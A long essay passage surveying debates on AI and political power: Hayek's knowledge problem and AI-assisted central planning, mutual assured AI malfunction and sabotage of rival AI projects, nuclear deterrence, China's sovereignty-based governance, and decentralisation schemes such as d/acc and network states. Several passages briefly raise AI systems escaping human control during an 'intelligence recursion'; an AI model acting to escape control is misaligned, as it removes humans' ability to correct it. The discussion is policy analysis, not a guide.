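The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic explanation of that handicap in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper knows which vessel is sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Planners cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in the details that matter. So the "man on the spot" has to decide, and he learns from prices what he needs to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know about the mine.

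*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI changes this. In the model, a head office deals with two local managers, who might each run a café. Central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. Without head office, a manager could still get a share α of the uncoordinated value. Central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. If managers could get half the uncoordinated value alone, for example, λ would have to exceed 2.5.

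The model represents Hayek's argument by assuming that managers have knowledge they cannot pass on. A café is then worth more if its manager owns it, because head office can't run it well without her and owning it gives her more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Once AI can record what she knows and send it to head office, the café is again worth more if head office owns it.

Head office must also be able to process all this information. If it can follow only K of N managers, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For example, there might be 100 managers who could each get half the value alone. If head office can follow only ten of them, coordination has to multiply the value of their effort about fifteenfold before central ownership is sure to win. If it can follow all 100, a multiple of about 1.5 is enough.

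Brynjolfsson and Hitzig found early signs of this centralisation in shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and give away samples, and Walmart's headquarters decided what every branch would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, but expect such situations to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

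Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replied that AI could just as well move knowledge from the centre to local owners. A café chain's head office has expertise in marketing and supply, and a café owner who could get that expertise from AI might not need the chain. On that view, AI could help decentralised regimes as much as authoritarian ones. Goldfarb also doubted whether a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies.

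Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* raises the deeper objection that markets create knowledge as well as passing it on. Sony's research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. The data showing that he was right did not exist until people bought Walkmans, so nobody could have collected it beforehand. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, agrees that prediction is not the same as discovery. He adds that a planner needs people to report truthfully, and that they may game whatever measure the planner uses.

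Supporters of central planning have been wrong about computers before. The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought a computer could solve the planners' equations in under half a second. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network to run the Soviet economy. The proposal alarmed US officials enough that the CIA set up a task force, but Soviet leaders refused to pay for the network. Harari's supporters can fairly answer that nobody tested the idea and that the computers of the time were far too weak, while Hayek's supporters would say that faster computers would have failed too.

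Better computation answers part of Hayek's argument. It can give a central government a good deal of knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and help it use more of that knowledge. It does not make frightened officials honest or show how well an untried product would sell. But an authoritarian state can benefit without abolishing markets. It can leave companies to discover new products while it uses AI to run its army, police and tax offices. That would reduce its old handicap, but would not give it the decisive advantage that Harari predicted.

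### What would change between states

Most of von Knebel's argument implies that democracies would lose their lead, not that they would fall behind. If machines do the research and the fighting on both sides, the side with more chips, factories and energy has the advantage, whoever governs it. An authoritarian state would pull ahead because of how it is governed only if it gained from doing something that a democracy can't or won't do.

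An authoritarian state might mobilise faster. A democratic government that wants to rearm has to persuade legislators, taxpayers and recruits. Dictators need some cooperation too, but with automated mines and factories they could order half the country's industry to switch to making drones. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that great powers' weapons have become so expensive that only governments that much of the public believes in can afford enough of them. In future, a state's ability to make weapons may no longer depend on its popularity. A decentralised regime would be the most exposed, since nobody in it could order a matching build-up.

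Von Knebel argues that autocracies' past ability to pour resources into making weapons may matter less if automation makes production cheap for everyone. One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* objected that the link between weapons and regimes is loose, since pikemen and gunpowder had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500 and democracy did not follow. Another argued that an invader still needs riflemen and some legitimacy to hold territory, because no number of robots can protect a mine from a hostile population unless the invader is willing to kill or expel them. A third replied that many wars now aim to destroy the enemy's forces and factories without occupying territory. In such a war, an authoritarian state with a robot army could threaten a democracy without having to govern it.

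An authoritarian state might also take more risks, because a dictator with a robot army would not have to worry about critics, voters, grieving families or mutinous conscripts. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which automation makes countries so self-sufficient that they treat their relations with each other as expendable, which would remove another reason for restraint. Democracies might become less careful too, if their own soldiers stayed at home. Taking more risks would not necessarily help authoritarian states win, however, because caution is part of the reason democracies have won so many wars, and a dictator with nobody to object may attack when he should not. A July 2025 RAND study, described in *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, concluded that AI might on balance make international relations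 more stable.

Success would help such a state export its methods. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* observes that forms of government have often spread with the power of the states that practise them. Democracy spread among the Greek cities when Athens was strong and oligarchy when Sparta was, and communism spread with Soviet power. An AI-equipped autocracy could offer foreign rulers surveillance, police robots and the software to run them. A ruler who bought these would depend less on his own people and more on his supplier, which could withhold updates or spare parts. The exporter would gain a client state whose military bases and votes in international bodies could help it in a contest with democracies.

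Democracies would then have to decide how much of their rivals' automation to copy. Many governments already fear that any limit they accept on military AI will help enemies who behave less responsibly, and Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* describes how this fear has kept them from turning principles into rules. People who expect AI to favour authoritarian states don't think democracies would gain much by automating too. If a democracy automates its army and police as its rival does, its leaders also stop needing their citizens' consent, but if it keeps human checks, it may be slower than its rival.

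The usual answer is that a democracy can choose which uses of AI to adopt, as Amodei proposes, and build guided drones without watching its whole population. Some checks may make it stronger, because journalists, courts and opposition politicians can expose a weapon that doesn't work or a war that is going badly. Harari would reply that a central AI could find such failures without their help. That is doubtful where people are afraid to report bad news, and some political scientists expect AI trained on self-censored data to mislead dictators further. If free criticism supplies information that no central system can collect, a democracy that copied its rival's controls to keep pace would lose that advantage.

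## The case for coexistence through deterrence and agreed limits

A democracy has less reason to copy its rival's controls if it can live beside the rival safely. Some writers think it can, and that different kinds of regime could all have advanced AI without any of them dominating the others. They disagree about what would keep the peace. Some proposals rely on threats, so that each power knows the others could wreck its AI projects if it tried to dominate them. Other proposals, including the Chinese government's, rely on common rules and respect for sovereignty.

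### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan based on threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their plan mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing partly because states would be tempted to attack a rival's project before it is finished. A state would be tempted whether it expected the rival to dominate the world or to lose control of the AI. MAIM would turn this temptation into a deterrent, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. States would threaten each other's AI projects rather than cities. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that runs from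 spying, through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, to physical strikes on data centres. They want states to explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a general war. They also want data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers involved. A runaway lead and a loss of control would both be most likely during one.

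IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the country in the lead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence.
2. China therefore sabotages the American project, or threatens to.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

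If all three steps hold, the United States will not build superintelligence alone. IAPS separates this forecast from a recommendation that often comes with it, that the two countries should improve their AI slowly and together while the threat of sabotage remains. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the recommendation too dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence through the threat of sabotage (MAIM). They argue that states will want to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not the practice has a name, and that known steps and regular talks are better than improvised attacks. They also see deterrence as a route to agreement, because rivals will not trust a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in. In their view, MAIM would only have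 to last for some years, until inspection could replace spying.

Under the plan, China and the United States would each only have to leave their most advanced AI projects visible to the other and open to attack. China would not have to hold elections, nor would the United States have to trust the Communist Party.

### Where the threat could fail

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and asks whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets in a war. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but think an intelligence recursion is definite enough. They add that deterrence can survive some ambiguity. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure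 with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how bad the attack would have to be.

However, a company handing over its research to AI would be much harder to notice than the American power grid going down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to the crucial role that AI coding agents already have in building AI. Human researchers could do a little less each month, so there might be no clear day when the recursion began.

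AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. A better training method, unlike a missile silo, is not visible to a spy satellite. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking at a certain point makes it more dangerous to misjudge where that point is. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes an earlier warning from him and two colleagues at the think tank RAND that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

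David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say the process would take months to years, and that if the shorter estimate is right, inspections would let states set an earlier red line.

Analysts disagree about whether sabotage would work. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are fragile, because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable points. Both could be right, since delaying a project is much easier than destroying it. A delay would be useful if the two governments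 used it to talk, but it would do little to reassure a government that thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence and would start again.

Even successful sabotage might not deter anyone. Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others pointed out that a country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival wrecks it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a country and sabotage would stop it nine times out of ten. If successful sabotage does no further harm, racing is worth 10 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the country races. Stopping becomes the better choice only if successful sabotage would inflict a loss of more than about 11 on top of the lost project.

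Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is in effect a list of such extra disadvantages. A country that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Gradually increasing pressure might persuade it to use less dangerous methods. If it still refused to negotiate, other states would know what it intended and could justify stronger action. The largest disadvantage is the risk of war, but the country carrying out the sabotage would bear that too.

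Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless, and they expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if AI in the leading country were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk to avoid permanent defeat. This creates a timing problem for MAIM. Early sabotage would be relatively safe, but few people would believe the threat of it until both sides were frightened and had very little time to think.

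Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite arrangement, called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing enough not to fall far behind, and disperse and protect its own systems. Mazarr argues that peace held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War and want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

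The two camps therefore give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would see a heavily protected project as a sign that its owner wants to dominate. Mazarr thinks protection removes the temptation to attack by making an attack pointless. His advice makes sense if superintelligence arrives unevenly over many years, as he expects, because there would be no single moment worth going to war over. If one country could suddenly take a large lead, protection would mainly help that country finish building superintelligence. Mazarr accepts that leaders' beliefs about which will happen matter at least as much as the truth.

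### How far the nuclear comparison holds

All of this assumes that a country without superintelligence would be helpless against one that had it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the assumption in a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth making only if the gain from success is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is the cost of making it. Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. If it has a one-in-ten chance, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. Secure weapons keep π low, so both sides wait.

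In the model's AGI race, waiting is unsafe. If the leader's AGI obeys it, the leader dominates the follower so completely that the follower cannot retaliate. If the AGI does not obey, the follower suffers the disaster too. Deterrence fails in the model only because of the assumption that AGI brings complete domination, even over a nuclear-armed rival.

The political scientist James Fearon rejects that assumption in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to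 invade.

To undo nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once or provide a nearly perfect defence against them. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Meanwhile, the opponent would add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and move its weapons. Fearon mentions a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He also notes that nuclear bombs can be delivered without missiles.

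Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker country can win a nuclear crisis if it cares more about what is at stake. AGI could make its owner much stronger in a conventional war without making the owner care more about the stakes in such a crisis.

If Fearon is right, the first step in the argument for MAIM is wrong, but different kinds of regime are more likely to coexist than MAIM's supporters think, because China would not need to attack American data centres to survive and the United States would not need to win the race.

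This reassurance has three limits. First, it covers only vital interests. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help an attacker seize less important territory, or help China disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan. Second, it covers only countries with nuclear weapons. A decentralised regime would probably have none, and if it did, its members would have to agree on who could threaten to use them. Third, a country could lose its independence without being invaded, through the AI-driven propaganda and surveillance that Amodei fears. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade a huge majority of whatever its owner wanted, and expects propaganda to make people more distrustful and divided. But a divided country might still find it hard to make a convincing nuclear threat.

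Even if Fearon is right about the technology, frightened leaders might not believe him. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, though he admits that companies seeking investors have good reason to do so. He also thinks China might be content to let the United States get there first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. That would fit what CNAS found about Chinese priorities, and Rendall and colleagues also see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If so, a Chinese attack on American data centres would destroy what China hoped to copy.

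### Is the danger in the waiting or in the race?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who wrote the collection's opening papers, disagree about when war is most likely. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got or what they would do if they fell behind. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open path to AGI would shorten this period. AGI might then help prevent wars, for instance by predicting how an opponent would interpret a blockade before anyone ordered one.

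Brundage thinks the danger comes from the race, because competing developers cut corners. His example is that companies sometimes used to hold a model back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside safety testers between a few days and a few weeks. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market's 2010 flash crash. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, whereas AI can change the military situation in weeks.

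Kreps's argument depends on the assumption that governments can follow their rivals' progress through published tests and their use of computing power. She recognises that an open country could lose out to a secretive rival, and that authoritarian states may be less willing to reveal what they have. China, for example, might keep its progress secret to gain an advantage in a crisis. But secrecy is a problem in democracies too, since American companies test and use models privately before releasing them. A fast race with hidden models would raise both Brundage's worry about speed and Kreps's worry about uncertainty.

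Brundage is also more convincing about timing. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI has since advanced much faster than Kreps's estimate suggested. This faster progress shortens the period she worries about, but governments have not built the shared understanding she hoped speed would bring.

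### China's case for sovereignty and common rules

China's government also says that countries with different systems can share the benefits of AI, but it starts from the principle of national sovereignty. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI. It opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system, and it opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI.

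China followed this in July 2025 with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which keeps sovereignty as a principle and adds practical proposals for countries to build more computing infrastructure, share open-source models, agree on technical standards, test AI for risks and help poorer countries use it. The plan gives the United Nations a central role. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference where the plan was released.

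On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish that organisation as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) also reported the signing. The founders include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, but also Indonesia, which elects its leaders. Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its declared aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair is broad enough for almost any government to accept, and does not by itself limit what a member may build.

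Separately, the United Nations General Assembly in August 2025 created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, and limited both bodies to non-military AI. China's action plan supports them, but the United States has been hostile. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's proposed members.

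Neither body has any such control, since the panel writes reports and the dialogue is a meeting. Washington's other worry is China's influence in international organisations, which its July 2025 AI Action Plan told officials to counter. At the Shanghai conference, Secretary-General António Guterres argued for a wider forum, saying, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." That argument appeals to many democracies too, especially those without leading AI companies.

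Non-interference appeals particularly to authoritarian governments. It would rule out the kind of AI help for dissidents that Amodei proposed, and it would let rulers buy foreign AI without having to accept election monitors or a free press. China wants the rule to apply before anyone wins the AI race, whereas Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would have come from a victorious United States that could later withdraw it.

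Liberals object that this protects governments from each other but not people from their own government. If a ruler uses a surveillance system bought abroad to find his critics, they lose their freedom, but no state has interfered with another, so other countries would be expected to keep quiet. China's documents mention privacy, fairness and human welfare, but they let each government decide what those words mean at home.

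Strict sovereignty also makes it harder to agree on safety. If an AI system escaped human control in one country, it could harm all the others, so they have a legitimate interest in how that country develops AI. To check, they would need to question engineers and examine computers on its territory. MAIM goes much further, because it treats spying and sabotage inside other countries as normal. A government could not consistently accept both MAIM and a strict rule of non-interference, though it might accept inspections in exchange for an end to sabotage.

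### Cooperation on ordinary AI, rivalry over the most powerful

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) predicts a fragmented coexistence, in which countries maintain relations without cooperating fully. It divides AGI into a "low" kind, which companies sell to the public, and a "high" kind, which states build for defence and intelligence. Engineers and companies working on low AGI deal with each other often and have specific problems to solve, so they can agree on standards and safety tests. Officials working on high AGI seldom meet their rivals and think about them in abstract terms, such as national survival, which makes secrecy and an arms race more likely.

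Max takes this from Tom Casier's 2020 study of the European Union and Russia, which found that trade and energy links continued while political relations collapsed. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU imposed sweeping sanctions and sharply reduced its purchases of Russian gas. Max allows for this, because he expects conflict to spread into ordinary business when political leaders decide it should. The cooperation therefore lasts only as long as leaders on both sides choose not to disrupt it.

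Events since 2024 only partly fit the prediction. The UN panel and dialogue deal with civilian AI, where Max would expect cooperation to be easiest, but the United States opposed the panel. American chip controls also heavily affect commercial AI. Yet one of the clearest agreements between the two powers concerns the most dangerous use of AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The two governments discussed AI again in 2026. Rendall and colleagues question whether every nuclear power would keep to such a limit, since the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for launching a retaliatory strike. Still, the agreement suggests that rivals may find it easier to cooperate on preventing a disaster they both fear than in markets where their companies compete.

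Another difficulty is that "low" and "high" AGI may be the same software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Inspections thorough enough to distinguish the two uses would also reveal commercial and military secrets. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its Claude models shows how thin the boundary between civilian and military AI is.

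Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree to give military systems distinct hardware, verifiable markings or special safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of large markets. Members could have different political systems as long as they shared an interest in being able to recognise each other's weapons. The cartel would have much less control over an armed group that took an open-weight civilian model and adapted it on its own machines.

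## The case for spreading power beyond states

An AI cartel, a winning coalition and a balance of mutual sabotage would all leave the big decisions to a few governments and companies. Vitalik Buterin distrusts all such plans. He co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain network that thousands of computers run without a central owner. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he complained that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

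Buterin cites a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even despotic empires had places the ruler had no time to watch, where opponents could regroup. By the 1940s, modern transport had weakened the protection of distance, and Buterin fears that AI will remove the limit on rulers' attention too. When he wrote, OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He reasons that similar technology might let 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country, and that such a regime might never fall.

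People use "decentralisation" for three ways of avoiding this. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people without central control. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl want citizens of democracies to use technology to cooperate across their differences. The investor Balaji Srinivasan wants online communities to acquire land and become countries.

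### Protection without a protector

Buterin calls his proposal defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants inventors and funders to concentrate on technologies that make it easier to protect people rather than those that make it easier to attack them.

Buterin thinks that whether technology favours attack or defence affects how people are governed. Small communities can look after themselves where defence is easy, but where attack is easy they need a strong protector, who may then stay in power permanently. His examples of the first case are Switzerland and Zomia, the South-East Asian highlands where stateless societies kept their independence, both of which were protected by mountains. He hopes that technology can give people on flat land similar protection.

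He wants to protect people from disease with clean indoor air, cheap tests, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions. He wants to protect them from hackers and snoopers with tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which could let someone prove that they are a citizen without revealing who they are. To counter falsehood, he likes Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that displays corrections when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. Each of these would also give governments less reason to coerce people. For example, a government that can get a vaccine to everyone within a month has less need to order people to stay at home.

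Critics from AI safety told Buterin that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build what he proposed. He considered this the most compelling objection to his essay, and in *d/acc* (2025) he added two restraints on AI. One is legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop an AI that does serious damage. He would also hold liable the owners of any equipment the AI hijacks, to give everyone with a large computer system a reason to secure it.

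The other brake is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed a permission every week. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could keep one army's chips running while switching off the rest. Buterin wants to prevent such exemptions because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules. If limits are necessary, he would rather limit everyone equally than follow Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then limit China.

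Buterin's proposals therefore rely heavily on states. Courts would have to award the damages, and governments would have to make chipmakers install the lock. He also calls both measures temporary, since five years from now a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that d/acc depends on Vitalik Buterin's followers building only protective technology, and on a culture that keeps approving of such restraint long after they are dead. This objection is stronger for AI models than for inventions like air filters. An air filter protects its owner even if nobody else shares the owner's values, but one AI developer who ignores the culture can release something dangerous to everyone.

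Money is another difficulty, because a business finds it hard to charge for something that it deliberately doesn't control. Buterin, Weyl and the economist Zoë Hitzig designed a method of paying for such work called quadratic funding. If n people give amounts c₁ to cₙ to a project, a matching fund tops up the total to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The method gives broad support more weight than a rich backer. A project receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. However, the method requires proof that the hundred donors are all different people, and Buterin reports complaints that it soon becomes a popularity contest.

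### Cooperation across differences

Tang and Weyl's book *Plurality* (2024) opposes both rule by a central AI and escape into unregulated markets. It proposes using technology to help people work with their social differences. Under this proposal, people would remain citizens of their countries and change how those countries make decisions.

Taiwan has gone furthest with this. In 2015 vTaiwan, a process run by civic volunteers with government support, took up the dispute over the ride-hailing company Uber. It used Polis, a program in which people write short statements and vote on one another's. They can't reply to statements, which removes the main way to start a quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike, then picks out the statements that all the groups support. Uber's supporters and opponents agreed on matters such as insurance and fair treatment of drivers, and officials drew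 on these points of agreement when they wrote new rules.

In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people about scam advertisements online, and about 450 people then met in small video groups to discuss what to do. That July the legislature passed a law that made platforms check their advertisers' identities and share liability for victims' losses. Buterin mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as an example of how the law can encourage defence against deception.

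Both cases suggest that a divided public can agree on more than its politicians suppose. But officials listened by choice, because vTaiwan's conclusions are not binding. Plurality spreads influence over the state but leaves the final decisions to the state. Taiwan also relies on its armed forces and American weapons to protect it against the threat from China.

### Communities that want to become countries

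Srinivasan set out his plan in *The Network State* (2022). An online community forms around a shared moral idea and learns to act together. Its members buy property in many places and link it through the internet, with a common currency and a public count of residents, income and land. Once these numbers are large enough, the community asks existing governments for diplomatic recognition. Buterin's essay *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) quotes one of Srinivasan's examples, a sugar-free society that starts by crowdfunding apartment buildings and gyms and might eventually ban sugar at the borders of its own small towns.

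Buterin tested part of the idea in 2023 with Zuzalu, a "popup city" that brought about 200 people to Montenegro for two months. Others copied it, and he found that two of the movement's original aims, new forms of government and legal autonomy, were often abandoned. Popups didn't need constitutions because people who disliked how one was run could start another, as members of an offshoot called Vitalia did when it split in two. A 30-day event also had little need for its own laws. Over time popups tended to become shorter and more like ordinary conferences, and Buterin now wants permanent sites.

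He also expects projects that experiment with culture, which he calls "tribes", to separate from projects that experiment with rules, which he calls "zones". *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix* quotes this prediction in its reply. If he is right, few groups will become network states in Srinivasan's sense, because a network state has to be both a tribe and a zone.

In *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, Buterin recalls that enthusiasts once sought full sovereignty, or at least autonomy in everything except foreign policy. They found that hardly any country would give up that much, so they began to ask only for what they needed. Exiles and nomads mainly need visas. People who want to run unusual businesses need exemptions from regulation, which are harder to get.

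Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, obtained more of these exemptions than almost anywhere else. Under a 2013 law, Honduras let private investors set up zones with their own regulations, taxes and courts. An American company founded Próspera, where a business can often choose which major country's rules to follow, or buy liability insurance instead. Biotech companies moved in to sell treatments they could not yet offer in the United States.

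Many Hondurans saw the zones as a surrender of national territory. Xiomara Castro promised to abolish them and won the presidency in 2021, and Congress voted unanimously the next year to repeal the law that allowed them. The company behind Próspera said that Honduras had guaranteed its legal status for 50 years. It claimed almost $11 billion, about a third of the country's annual output, at the World Bank's arbitration centre under a trade treaty with the United States. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the zones were unconstitutional. The arbitrators decided early in 2025 that the company did not have to go through Honduran courts first.

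Buterin advises such projects to agree clear rules with the host country in advance. Próspera had done so, but voters later replaced the government that agreed to them. Próspera's investors then sought protection under a treaty between states.

### Who provides defence and law

| Case | What people run for themselves | Who defends them | Whose law they rely on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan's consultations | Discussion of policy | Taiwan's armed forces | Taiwan's legislature and courts |
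| Swiss cantons | Much taxation, schooling and policing | The federal army | Cantonal and federal law |
| Próspera | Business rules and private arbitration | Honduras | Disputed Honduran law and a trade treaty |
| Popup cities | Daily life and culture | The host country | The host country's law |
| Open-weight AI communities | Running and altering models | The states where members live | Those states' contract and copyright law |

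All five depend on a state for defence. Switzerland comes closest to an exception, because its 26 cantons together make up the state. But mountains and local self-rule were not enough to protect the old Swiss confederation, which had no strong centre and fell to a French army in 1798. After a short civil war in 1847, the cantons adopted a federal constitution, and they now share an army, a currency and a supreme court.

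Open-weight communities are harder to shut down than a zone, because a government can repeal a zone's law but can't recall every copy of a published model. These communities still depend on outsiders for chips and new models.

### Dealing with states

A decentralised regime's main power against states is that people can leave them. People who flee an authoritarian state alone are often isolated, but Buterin thinks several hundred who move together could support one another and perhaps build a movement for reform at home. They could use an assurance contract, in which each person lists acceptable destinations and promises to go to one if enough others do. Such a group can also bargain with potential host countries. Buterin suggests a democracy might give a community a fixed number of visas and judge it by its members' conduct, which would be cheaper than vetting each applicant separately.

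Leaving hurts a state only if it needs the people who leave. If von Knebel is right that automation will free rulers from depending on workers and soldiers, an authoritarian government might be glad to see its critics go. It could also stop them at the border or hold their relatives hostage.

Common standards need less trust. Volunteer engineers wrote many of the internet's basic protocols, and networks everywhere adopted them because each gained from connecting to the others. Decentralised bodies could develop standards in the same way for proofs of identity, contracts between AI agents, and tests of model safety. This approach works when everyone benefits from doing as others do, but it works badly for a ban on designing dangerous viruses, where someone who cheats may gain from everyone else's restraint. An authoritarian state can also adopt a standard without allowing the freedom its designers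 intended, as China did when it joined the internet and censored it.

Trade gives both authoritarian and democratic states a reason to leave a decentralised neighbour alone. Buterin says advocates of free cities often point to early Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Those cities grew rich because a larger power found their separate rules useful. But the larger power can later restrict that autonomy, as Beijing did in 2020 when it imposed a national security law that ended much of Hong Kong's political freedom.

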